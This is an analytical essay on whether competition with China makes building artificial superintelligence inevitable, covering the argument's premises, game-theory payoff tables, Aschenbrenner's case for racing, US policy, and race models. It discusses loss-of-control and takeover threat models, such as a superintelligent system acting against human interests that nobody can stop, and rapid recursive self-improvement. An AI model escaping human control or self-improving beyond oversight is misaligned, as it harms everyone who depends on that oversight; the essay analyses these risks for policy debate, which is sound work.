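# The argument that competition with China makes artificial superintelligence inevitable

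## The argument, its premises and the games that describe it

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical AI system that would greatly exceed human performance in nearly all cognitive work. Companies in the United States and China are working towards it. Many researchers fear a loss of control, in which such a system acts against human interests and nobody can stop it. Some of them want governments to ban its development until developers know how to make it safe. The usual reply is that competition with China makes ASI inevitable.

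In a typical exchange from October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until the public supported building it and scientists broadly agreed that developers could do so safely. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, answered that Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, had a roadmap towards superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion of investment. It argued that the United States would "hand an enormous advantage to China" if it stopped alone. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the standard objection to a ban and sets out to dispute it.

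The argument's first premise is that if one state will accept the risks of building superintelligence, its rivals must accept them too, because a state that holds back will end up at the mercy of one that does not. The second is that no state can count on the others to hold back. The conclusion is that somebody will build superintelligence, whatever anyone would have preferred. Researchers call this a race dynamic, in which each side moves faster or takes more risk because it expects the other to do so.

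### Six premises

Mateusz, writing in 2025 at the research group Convergence Analysis, observed that people usually debate the argument's conclusion rather than its assumptions. The argument makes at least six assumptions.

1. Developers can build superintelligence soon by continuing their present work.
2. Whoever builds it first gains a decisive and lasting advantage.
3. The rival will press on whatever the other side does.
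4. Coming second is worse than the risk of disaster that a state takes by racing.
5. Nobody could check and enforce an agreement to stop.
6. Each state acts as one player that decides for all its companies.

Premise 1 has grown stronger in recent years. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 experts put the chance of AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047 at 50%. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that many now expect it within a decade. The main reason to expect rapid progress is recursive self-improvement, in which AI accelerates the research that produces its successors. Rendall and colleagues think the engineering that coding agents already do is arguably an early stage of this. But Mateusz points out that nobody knows what conditions recursive self-improvement requires or where its limits lie.

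Premise 2 describes what the philosopher Nick Bostrom termed a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate every rival. A superintelligent system would not automatically confer one, and *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) names two further conditions. The jump in military power has to come very fast, since a gradual one would give rivals time to catch up or interfere. The system also has to defeat nuclear deterrence, so that a nuclear-armed country could no longer credibly threaten to retaliate. The political scientist James Fearon, cited by Rendall and colleagues, expects that countermeasures could preserve deterrence even against a superintelligence. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) accepts that the United States cannot just stop while China continues, but asks how a marginal lead on a frontier model would become military domination when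 manufacturing, energy and logistics also matter. Advocates of racing have mostly not answered in detail. Mateusz found that their advice tends to stop at reaching powerful AI before the rival does.

Premise 3 is that China would continue towards superintelligence even if the United States held back, which is a stronger claim than the obvious one that China is developing AI. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is trying to get there first, but they add that it might feel compelled to if talk of a race takes hold. People can therefore make premise 3 true by acting on it, and Mateusz gives the same warning about an American crash programme.

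Premise 4 compares two bad outcomes, as did the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which meant that losing to an adversary was worse than risking nuclear war. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, fear that officials could reason in the same way about a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. Katzke and Futerman, who oppose racing, give an example of how a government might reach that conclusion. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and believes it has a 90% chance of controlling it. If it abstains, it expects a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence instead, and it considers Chinese domination exactly as bad as an uncontrolled system. Building then carries a 10% chance of the worst outcome and abstaining carries 20%, so a state that cares only about its own survival builds.

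The argument depends heavily on counting domination by China as "exactly as bad" as extinction. If Chinese developers would also lose control one time in ten, and we ignore any gain from winning, the two options are equally bad when officials count domination by China as about 44% as bad as extinction. Below that figure, the United States does better to abstain. In a similar case, the physicist Arthur Compton judged domination to be far less bad than extinction. Discussing the possibility that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere, he held that it would be better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to take that chance with all of mankind.

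Katzke and Futerman are optimistic on premise 5. They expect that inspectors could easily tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI, and that the project would be separate from the rest of the economy. States have verified agreements under these conditions before. The separation looks doubtful, since the companies closest to superintelligence also sell AI to the public. Rendall and colleagues worry that, in the long run, better algorithms will probably let people develop superintelligence on widely accessible hardware. Premise 5 could therefore be true in fifteen years even if it is false today.

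Most of the formal work adopts premise 6 as a simplification. Roussel and colleagues use it but list it among the limits of their model, because a government also plays games at home. An American ruling party that faces a presidential election every four years may choose what helps it now over what helps the country later. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2024) reports that simulation exercises produced races between companies, between companies with state backing, and directly between states. Races between companies arose especially where states gave the companies wide freedom and ignored the risks. If premise 6 fails, a government that cannot control its companies cannot keep a promise to stop. But some of the racing at home would have nothing to do with China, and ordinary domestic law could slow it.

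### Prediction, policy and excuse

People draw three conclusions from these premises, often together. The first is a prediction that somebody will build superintelligence. The second is a policy that a particular state, usually the United States, should build it first. The third is an excuse for any state or company to carry on, on the grounds that holding back would change nothing.

| Conclusion | Premises it depends on | What it can do without |
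|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 1 and 5, plus at least one capable developer who goes on | The truth of 2 and 4; it is enough that decision-makers believe them |
| Policy | 1 to 5, plus the ability to win and a good use for the victory | Certainty that anyone will succeed |
| Excuse | 1, 5 and a very strong form of 3 | 2 and 4 |

The prediction depends more on officials' beliefs than on the facts, because officials who wrongly think that the winner takes everything will race just as hard as officials who are right about it. It also does not require everyone to race. Rendall and colleagues mention the "unilateralist's curse", the tendency of the least cautious member of a group to settle the outcome for all. The more developers there are, the more likely it is that one of them goes ahead. The group is small at present, a point the essay *On Inevitability* (2026) emphasizes. It argues that a few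 companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars to move the frontier slightly are much easier to regulate than a lone genius with a laptop.

The same essay makes the useful point that "inevitable" means nothing without a time frame, since almost anything will happen if one waits long enough. Superintelligence may well exist at some time in the next million years, but that is no reason to build it this decade.

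The argument for the policy requires more premises than the prediction does, because it must also show that the policy is a good idea. Mateusz breaks it into four theses: the technology is possible, it would be good for the United States to get it first, the United States can get it soon enough to justify the cost, and the attempt remains the best option after China and others have reacted to it. Someone can accept the first three and reject the last, for instance because the reaction might be a war. The policy also depends on doing the work safely at racing speed, because a state gains nothing from building the technology first if it loses control of it.

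People who accept most of the premises can support other policies. RAND, an American policy research organisation, has proposed one called "Freedom of Action". According to Clark's (2026) summary in *Import AI 473*, RAND argues that the United States should spend money now to keep its options open, because nobody knows how the path to superintelligence will run. The spending would cover ways to see what AI developers at home and abroad are doing, technology for verifying agreements, and plans for a crisis. A government could follow this advice even if it believed that China would never stop.

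The excuse looks the most modest of the three, but it needs the strongest version of premise 3. Restraint changes nothing only if the rival would build the same system, on the same date and with the same danger, whatever the other side did. A two-year delay would be a change if safety researchers used the time. The rival's speed may also depend on the leader's. Katzke and Futerman expect that spies would steal much of what an American project produced, including model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system), as Soviet spies took key information from the Manhattan Project. In that case the leader's work would speed up the rival's, and the rival would have less to steal if the leader slowed down.

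The excuse also conflicts with the policy. Anyone who believes that the first side to build superintelligence gains a decisive advantage must think it matters enormously who is first, so they cannot also believe that one side's restraint would make no difference. They can claim at most that restraint would not affect whether superintelligence arrives.

### One table of payoffs, four games

Two terms from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, come up constantly in this debate. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no side can gain by changing only its own choice. A dominant strategy is a side's best choice whatever the other side does. According to Roussel and colleagues, critics of a ban hold that racing is the dominant strategy for each state even when both know it could end in catastrophe.

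Two states, A and B, can each race (develop at full speed) or pause (stop for safety). If both pause, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 1, because both face the danger and neither gains a lead over the other. People disagree mainly about the other two payoffs, so for now they are written with the standard letters: T ("temptation") for a state that races alone and S ("sucker") for a state that pauses alone. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

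| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | S, T |
| A races | T, S | 1, 1 |

T is the payoff to a state that pursues superintelligence alone. It is 4 if that state expects a great prize at a tolerable risk, and 2 if the danger of losing control cancels much of the prize's value. S is the payoff to the state left behind. It is 0 if that state ends up at its rival's mercy, and 1.5 if the rival, with no competitor close behind, works more carefully and some of the benefits spread, which makes being left behind slightly better than a race between the two. Because T and S are both uncertain, there are four possible games.

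| T | S | If the rival pauses | If the rival races | Equilibria | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | Race | Race | Both race | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 2 | 0 | Pause | Race | Both pause, or both race | Trust dilemma |
| 4 | 1.5 | Race | Pause | One races and the other pauses | Chicken |
| 2 | 1.5 | Pause | Pause | Both pause | Pausing is dominant |

In the prisoner's dilemma, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing if B pauses, and 1 by racing and 0 by pausing if B races. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both paused. The game is named after a story about two suspects who each do better by confessing, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both kept silent. In this game, a rival's willingness to take risks does force a state to follow. But A would also race against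 a perfectly cautious B, to get 4 instead of 3, so a government in this position cannot honestly say that it races only because its rival does.

If T falls to 2, that temptation disappears. If B pauses, A now prefers 3 to 2 and pauses too. If B races, A still prefers 1 to 0 and races. This is a trust dilemma, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) describes under its older name, the stag hunt: two hunters can bring down a stag together, but either may abandon the other for a hare. Both states pausing and both racing are equilibria, and which one they reach depends on what each expects of the other. If A thinks B will pause with probability *p*, pausing is worth 3*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. A should therefore pause if *p* is above one half. A state needs more trust to pause if it has more to fear from being left behind.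 With S at −2 instead of 0, for example, the threshold would rise to three quarters. A rival's appetite for risk therefore forces a state to follow only if the state has too little trust that the rival will pause.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a stag hunt, or trust dilemma, poses little difficulty once the players move in turn and can see each other's moves. If A pauses first, B can get 3 by pausing or 2 by racing, so B pauses. In the prisoner's dilemma, B would respond to the same pause by racing, which pays 4. Premise 5, on checking an agreement, is therefore very important to the whole argument, because if the game is a trust dilemma, being able to see what the rival is doing may be nearly enough to get both sides to pause.

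Chicken takes its name from two drivers who speed towards each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. With T at 4 and S at 1.5, A does better to race if B pauses, but if B races, A does better to pause and get 1.5 than to race and get 1. Premise 3 then counts against the conclusion people usually draw from it, because a state that is sure its rival will press on has a reason to stop. Each side also has a motive to look reckless, like a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window where the other driver can see it.

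Yielding in chicken doesn't prevent superintelligence, though, because the other side still builds it. If neither state knows who will give way, both may go ahead. In another equilibrium, each state chooses at random, pausing with probability one third, so both race four times in nine and both pause only one time in nine. Chicken supports the prediction that somebody will build superintelligence almost as well as the prisoner's dilemma does, but it gives much less support to the advice to build it first.

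When T is 2 and S is 1.5, pausing is the better choice whatever the rival does. If the rival pauses, a state gets 3 by pausing and 2 by racing. If the rival races, it gets 1.5 by pausing and 1 by racing. Both states therefore pause without needing an agreement.

The games also show that the six premises omit a claim needed to make racing a dominant strategy. Premise 4 amounts to the claim that S is lower than 1, meaning that a state would rather join a race than lose one. That holds in both the prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma. For racing to be dominant, T must also be higher than 3, meaning that a state prefers racing alone to a mutual pause. The argument does not need this second claim if premise 3 holds, because what a state would do against a rival that paused is irrelevant if the rival is certain to race. If premise 3 is in doubt, the argument depends on the size of T, which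 in turn depends on how much the risk of losing control reduces the value of winning. Analysts disagree over which game fits superintelligence largely because they disagree about the size of that reduction.

Robert Jervis's *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), a classic article on why states with common interests fail to act on them, makes the same point more generally. Cooperation is more likely when a state loses little by being exploited (a higher S) and gains little by exploiting others (a lower T). It is also more likely when states gain a lot from mutual cooperation, lose a lot from mutual conflict, and expect each other to cooperate. A government can try to change several of these conditions. For example, sharing the benefits of AI would raise S, and honest evidence of danger would lower officials' estimate of T if it had been too high.

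### Why a race can stop short

Even if the prisoner's dilemma is the right game and racing is the dominant strategy for both states, it does not follow that either will succeed in building artificial superintelligence.

Whether a strategy is dominant depends on the payoffs. A frightening accident that lowered each government's estimate of T from 4 to 2 would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, even if the rivalry did not change. People also do not always play as the theory prescribes. In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at RAND, had two colleagues play a prisoner's dilemma a hundred times, and the pair did not always defect. The mathematician John Nash, after whom the equilibrium is named, replied that a long series of rounds is a different game from a single round because players can respond to each other's moves. States also make decisions about AI repeatedly.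 Roussel and colleagues list the fact that their model has only one round among its limitations.

A strategy is a decision to attempt something, and the attempt may fail for technical reasons. Roussel and colleagues include a term for this uncertainty in their model, reasoning that no one is sure superintelligence is possible at all. Mateusz describes several ways a race could peter out. Progress could plateau, companies could find that narrower, tool-like AI earns more money, or the two powers could settle into a stand-off like the Cold War, each with formidable military AI and neither with a decisive lead. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose both states are certain to race, present methods would succeed within ten years with probability 0.7, and war or political upheaval would leave the work undisturbed with probability 0.8. The chance of superintelligence within ten years is then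 56%.

Premise 2 is why war belongs in that sum. If the first superintelligence would give its owner command over everyone else, the state that is behind has a strong reason to stop the leader before it finishes. Katzke and Futerman think a rival might attack data centres and chip factories with cyberweapons or conventional weapons, hoping to keep the fighting limited. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either power attacking a nuclear-armed state over work that looks harmless, but think an attack would be more likely if one side's systems were visibly improving themselves very quickly. They also note that Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and that a crisis over the island's status could grow into a war.

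## Aschenbrenner's case for racing and its adoption in Washington

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI on controlling superhuman AI, published the 165-page essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. It is probably the most developed public case for racing. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes it as the essence of the view it attacks. The essay's opening chapters argue for premise 1, that the technology is near. As Lawfare summarised them, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does complex knowledge work at least as well as people, could arrive as soon as 2027. Lawfare also noted that Aschenbrenner was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the thesis. That gives him a financial reason to want people to believe it, but it doesn't make any step of the argument wrong.

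### The argument step by step

Aschenbrenner begins his chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, by picturing billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than the smartest human, inventing weapons day and night. He expects them to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. He illustrates the effect of such a gap with the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, in prepared defences. The American-led coalition had no real advantage in troops or tanks, but its technology was 20 to 30 years more advanced. It won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner concludes that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be just as decisive, which is premise 2.

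If AI makes military progress about ten times faster, a lead of two or three years equals 20 or 30 years of ordinary progress, but a six-month lead equals only five. Progress would have to run 40 times faster than normal to turn six months into 20 years. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months could still be enough if there is an intelligence explosion, meaning very rapid recursive self-improvement, because a few months might then separate roughly human-level systems from vastly superhuman ones.

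Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the Gulf War comparison doesn't show what would happen to China. Aschenbrenner argues separately that superintelligence would defeat nuclear deterrence. He writes that better sensors could find the quietest submarines, swarms of mouse-sized drones could sabotage missiles on the ground, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every remaining missile.

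Aschenbrenner's essay presents premise 3, that China will press on regardless, as a forecast. In 2024 he did not think China's leaders had understood what AGI would mean, and he wrote about what would follow "if and when" they did. He expected soaring AI revenues and trillion-dollar computing clusters to make them understand. He compared China to Google, which seemed far behind OpenAI in late 2022 but was competing hard a year and a half later. He thought China could catch up by building more and by stealing. In a decade it had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total, and he judged its domestically made chips good enough, although they delivered only a third to a half as much performance for the money.

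Aschenbrenner supports premise 4, that coming second is worse than the risk of disaster, by describing a dictator with superintelligence. Robotic soldiers and police would never mutiny, and near-perfect lie detectors would find every dissenter. Coups and revolts have threatened every dictatorship, but they might not threaten this one. Aschenbrenner says his fear does not depend on American values being better. He doesn't know which values are right, so he wants a world that can still correct its mistakes. His argument is the best one for ranking Chinese domination alongside extinction, since both would be permanent.

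Aschenbrenner calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful". His main objection is that either side could break out of it too easily, rather than that nobody could check it (premise 5). In the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union could safely cut their arsenals because each kept thousands of warheads. If one had cheated and built a few hundred more, it would still have faced destruction. An agreement to have no nuclear weapons at all would be far less stable, because the first side to cheat would have the only bombs. Aschenbrenner thinks an agreement to hold back from superintelligence would be similarly unstable, as a few months of secret work could be decisive. This objection depends on premise 2. If a lead of months were not decisive, a cheat would gain little, and inspectors would have time to notice.

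Aschenbrenner does want an eventual deal with China. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for rules against spreading the technology. But China would receive this offer when it had the most to gain from attacking American data centres, and Aschenbrenner warns that the incentives for a first strike would be "tremendous".

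### Why he wants a long lead

Aschenbrenner advises building a large lead rather than simply going fast. He expects the intelligence explosion to be dangerous and thinks developers may need to pause in the middle of it, perhaps for six months, to make sure they can control their systems. A country with a two-year lead could pause for that long, but he writes that a two-month lead would leave "no margin at all for safety" and the country would almost certainly keep racing.

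This is why he devotes a chapter, *Lock Down the Labs*, to theft. A finished AI system is a large file, and a rival who copies it doesn't have to repeat the work of building it. He was even more worried about algorithmic secrets, the technical discoveries that make training more efficient. He thought having them could soon be worth as much as having a computing cluster 10 to 100 times larger, and he expected the key ones to leak to China within 12 to 24 months. Google DeepMind, which perhaps had the best security of any AI company, rated itself at level 0 on a scale where level 4 gives some chance of stopping the most capable states. He argued that companies could close this gap only with government help. According to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), RAND similarly found that companies on their own may be unable to stop determined states from stealing model weights.

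Aschenbrenner would accept slower research in exchange for better security. He argues that a country can stay ahead at 90% speed if it keeps its secrets, but that leaking everything would erase its lead even at full speed. He admits that companies won't make this trade by themselves, because a company that slows down by 10% loses ground to its American competitors. He therefore treats premise 6, that each state acts as one player, as a goal for the government rather than an existing fact.

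A weakness of the plan is that the leader may not be able to stop when it is supposed to. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's term "capability restraint" for the ability to hold back when tests show that a system is becoming too dangerous. Much safety research consists of such tests, and they are of little use to a developer that cannot act on the results. A government that had spent years removing obstacles to faster AI development would then have to impose one. It would also need to have a long lead already. In the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute says the usual estimate of the lead was until recently about seven months, which is closer to Aschenbrenner's two months than to his two years.

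### From the essay to federal policy

On 19 November 2024, five months after the essay appeared, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published its annual report. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the first of the report's 32 recommendations was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to acquire AGI. The Commission defined AGI as systems that match or exceed human abilities in every cognitive domain. In early February 2025, commissioners were still promoting the idea in an interview with Axios (2025). Axios found broad support in both parties for beating China but little for regulating AI companies.

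The new administration also talked about a race. Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race* collects the main statements from early 2025. Soon after returning to office, President Donald Trump signed an executive order to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". In February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that American AI would remain the world's "gold standard". In May, David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, cited the need to win the race as a reason for selling advanced chips to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. That same month, the Senate Commerce Committee, under the Republican Ted Cruz, held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race".

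The administration's strategy, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), followed in July 2025. It has "Winning the Race" in its title and opens with Trump's call for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". It contains more than 90 actions under three headings: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Global Government Forum's *US federal government launches action plan to ‘win AI race’* (2025) reported that the White House compared the task to the space race. The plan also covers safety. According to *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI policy documents, it includes work on evaluating AI systems, understanding how they function and preventing their use in biological attacks.

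The federal government adopted Aschenbrenner's conclusion more readily than his conditions, so by his own argument the United States was racing in the way he had warned against. He wanted the biggest computing clusters in the United States and "not in dictatorships that offer easy money", but the government was approving chip sales to Gulf monarchies. The Action Plan also promoted open-source AI, which anyone can download, although he had wanted secrecy. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach finds that the essay's forecasts were more accurate on computing and energy than on politics, and that commercial deals and looser export controls departed from the security response Aschenbrenner had expected.

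The government's aims also depend less on premise 2 than Aschenbrenner's do. A country can want its chips and models to dominate the world market without believing that anyone is about to take control of the planet. Beall (2025) addressed superintelligence directly in testimony to a House committee in June 2025. He called for the United States to outcompete China commercially and militarily, but argued that the race to superintelligence itself "cannot be won – only survived". He was open to a narrow deal with China if the two sides could verify it.

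AI companies had helped spread the story. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement the day after Trump's inauguration to tell the president that "America Must Win the AI War". The investor Marc Andreessen had already used the prospect of Chinese dominance to argue against safety regulation. Both men stood to gain if the government spent more on AI or regulated it less.

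By 2026 advocates were making stronger claims about the value of a lead. Dmitri Alperovitch, a cybersecurity entrepreneur quoted in the *Washington Examiner*, predicted that whoever had the best models and infrastructure would probably win "the 21st century". In September 2026 the *Washington Post* columnist Marc Thiessen quoted an even stronger claim from Chris Brose, a former staff director of the Senate Armed Services Committee, who held that a lead lost to self-improving AI can never be regained. If he is right, a government has only one chance to make this decision correctly, and waiting for better evidence could itself be an irreversible mistake.

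### Does the first superintelligence win?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept for most of their paper that AGI is coming soon and that a rival's victory would be terrible. Their first doubt about premise 2 is that dominating a rival may take a large lead in capability. If AI advances through a series of levels, it may take a system at level 30 to dominate a rival at level 15, and a rival at level 29 might be quite safe. Racers tend to imagine a level at which a system can dominate everyone below it, including a rival only one level down. A modern army would crush an army from 1916, but that doesn't show it would crush one from last year.

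Rivals can also keep the gap small by stealing a model's weights or by distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think no AI company could currently prevent a determined state from stealing weights, and distillation requires only a customer's access. The Free Press' *How China Is Stealing America's AI* (2026) argues that theft is helping publicly downloadable Chinese models undercut the American companies that spend roughly $700 billion a year on data centres and chips. If so, some of that American spending is speeding up China's progress.

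A rival that fails to catch up can try sabotage. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Wang (who had bought the advertisement) proposed in 2025 that states should rely on this threat. Under their scheme, called mutual assured AI malfunction, any state that tried to build superintelligence would expect others to disable the project with spies, cyberattacks or, as a last resort, missiles. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that this stand-off could last. Better algorithms would eventually let developers do without the large data centres that make good targets, and a project safe from hackers would leave its rivals with only missiles. But even an unstable threat makes it harder for anyone to pull far ahead.

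An intelligence explosion could give one country a wide lead before rivals had time to steal or attack anything. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that a country has a decisive advantage only if it remains in control of its systems, and that it is most likely to lose control during very rapid self-improvement. The scenario that makes premise 2 most plausible is therefore also the one in which a state is least likely to benefit from winning.

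Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express these points as payoffs. In the notation used for the four games, they begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which a state that races alone gets T = 4 and a mutual pause is worth 3. Their doubts about a decisive advantage lower T to 3, and they conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. Racing is no longer always better than pausing, but it is never worse. If the rival pauses, a state gets 3 whether it races or pauses, and if the rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. A government with any doubt that its rival will pause would therefore still race. The game becomes a trust dilemma only if a mutual pause is worth more than T. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that cooperation has other benefits, and they leave out of these payoffs the possibility that extinction is much worse than a rival's victory. Either would be enough to make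 the game a trust dilemma. They decline to say what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race whatever happens, because they do not think any state is in that position.

### When a lead grows and when it fades

Whether Brose is right depends partly on how the pace of self-improvement changes as AI systems get better. Suppose a follower goes through the same stages as the leader, six months later, and the first doubling of capability takes a year. The table gives the leader's capability as a multiple of the follower's when the leader completes its first, third and fifth doublings.

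| Each further doubling takes | After the first | After the third | After the fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as long as the one before | 1.4 | 2.8 | 8.7 |
| The same time | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Twice as long as the one before | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.02 |

If each doubling takes half as long as the last, the gap grows rapidly, and within two years the leader reaches whatever limits physics sets. If every doubling takes the same time, the follower always stays six months behind. If each doubling takes longer than the last, a six-month lead soon makes almost no difference.

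Nobody knows which row describes AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Miles Brundage and a colleague on diminishing returns to computing power and data, which would put AI in the bottom row and make catching up easier than pushing ahead. But better systems might find better algorithms, which would produce still better systems. That loop could be very fast because it could run on existing chips, while a loop that needed new chips would have to wait for people or robots to build factories. Philosophers and forecasters have published arguments about whether the software loop would speed up or run out of easy discoveries, but they haven't settled the question.

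Even the case in the top row does not establish Brose's conclusion. The follower in that case goes through the same explosion six months later and reaches the same limits, so its disadvantage becomes permanent only if the leader uses those six months to stop it. The claim that a lost lead can never be regained therefore rests partly on the assumption that the winner would disarm or cripple a nuclear power within half a year. Brose could reply that China would do this to the United States, but an American government that did not intend to do it to China could not count on keeping its own lead for good.

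A lead of months would also have to produce usable military force within months. Some of the weapons Aschenbrenner describes could be ready that quickly, above all superhuman hacking that shuts down an enemy's forces, because software needs no factory, but others could not. He thinks an economy of robot factories could grow by tens of percent a year, but even at 30% an economy takes more than two and a half years to double. Allan Dafoe and Jeffrey Ding, whom Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite, studied earlier general-purpose technologies. They doubt that states will quickly turn AI into military dominance, because much of a state's strength lies in having large numbers of weapons.

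A lead of months is most dangerous if AI self-improvement accelerates on existing chips, if cyberattacks alone can disable a nuclear arsenal, and if the leader can keep its secrets and control its systems for long enough to act. It is less dangerous if progress gets harder, if rivals can copy models cheaply, or if victory requires mass production. Governments can influence some of these conditions. For example, a state that hardened its nuclear command systems against hacking would make a rival's lead less decisive.

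Some critics think it is a mistake to look for a decisive moment at all. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* questions the assumption, dominant in Washington by its account, that the first country to reach AGI gains a durable and possibly permanent lead. It warns that American strategy may focus too much on one dimension of the competition. Bauschard asks which capabilities a country is supposed to lead in, by how much and for how long. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength. The space race had a finish line in the first moon landing, whereas a country can achieve "dominance" in AI one year and lose it the next.

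Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly remark that there is no such thing as a GDP race, because countries compete over GDP but nobody wins. If no lead in AI would be decisive, coming second would be damaging, but the loser could catch up later and would have no reason to accept a risk of extinction to avoid it. This view rejects premise 2, so it is only as strong as the case against an intelligence explosion. Evidence that AI spreads slowly through factories and armies today does not rule out a sudden jump later. But the advocates of racing are asking governments to take a very large risk, and they have not shown that such a jump would put whoever achieved it in command of the world.

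### Does talk of a race bring one about?

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in 2018 that talk of an AI race could do harm even if nobody was racing, since it could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict between states more likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a state that races shows its rival that it wants a decisive advantage, which gives the rival a reason to want one too. They say racing can also convince the rival, wrongly, that mutual restraint was never possible. They did not think a race to AGI had begun by 2025, because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries and many leading models were free to download. In a 2025 paper that they quote, Ó hÉigeartaigh found neither public statements nor evidence of investment to support the view that China was racing to AGI.

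This objection doesn't matter in a prisoner's dilemma, where both sides would race whatever their leaders said, but in a trust dilemma what leaders say can decide the result. With the payoffs used earlier, a state pauses only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to pause. A president who announces that the race is on and that America must win makes Chinese leaders think an American pause is less likely. If they speed up in response, that seems to prove the president right.

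Aschenbrenner replies that China will notice anyway. Rising revenues, enormous data centres and the systems themselves are visible to everyone, so American politicians cannot keep China unaware by being careful about what they say. That seems right about China's interest in AI but less convincing about its reasons. A government that sees a booming industry may want a share of it, whereas one that hears a rival will soon have power over it may feel it has to develop the technology first. The effect of speeches is hard to isolate, since the United States was also restricting chip exports and spending heavily. China also has its own motives. On Brookings' podcast *The Beijing Brief* (2026), David Edelman said that a political and economic imperative in China did revolve around a race, while in the United States the word looked more like a justification for policies chosen for other reasons.

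Others reply that ignoring a real rival would be worse than provoking one. Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under President Joe Biden, said on a Carnegie Endowment podcast that if China dominated AI, models carrying the Communist Party's values could spread around the world. That concern would remain even if superintelligence never arrived. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that China favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat while Americans obey the law, much as the institute says Germany cheated after the Treaty of Versailles. It also argues that China wants limits because it is behind. This second motive is a better basis for a deal than the institute allows, because a country that expects to lose a race has an interest in calling it off. The suspicion of cheating is a reason to insist on inspections before signing anything.

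Wrongly trusting China is the worse mistake only if premise 2 is true. If a few months' lead would decide everything, a government that wrongly trusted China could lose for good, while one that wrongly feared China would have wasted money and started an avoidable race. If leads fade, the first government could recover, and the avoidable race becomes the more serious error because it raises the risk of losing control of AI. Better security at AI companies makes sense either way. It protects the lead that Aschenbrenner wants to use for safety work if China is racing, and it removes China's cheapest way to start racing if it is not.

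## Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of a race that erodes safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) had already put Aschenbrenner's worry about short leads into a small mathematical model. The paper appeared in *AI & Society* in 2016, and much of the later work on AI races builds on it. The competitors in the model are "teams", which could be companies or states.

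### How a short lead erodes safety

Each team has a capability, which stands for its talent, money and other resources. It chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the system first. The chance that the system works properly equals the winner's safety level, so a winner with a level of 0.8 has a one in five chance of causing a disaster. A disaster harms every team equally.

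A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *W* if a rival wins safely. *W* is the winner's advantage, which Armstrong and colleagues call "enmity". If *W* is 0, a team does not care who wins, while if *W* is 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

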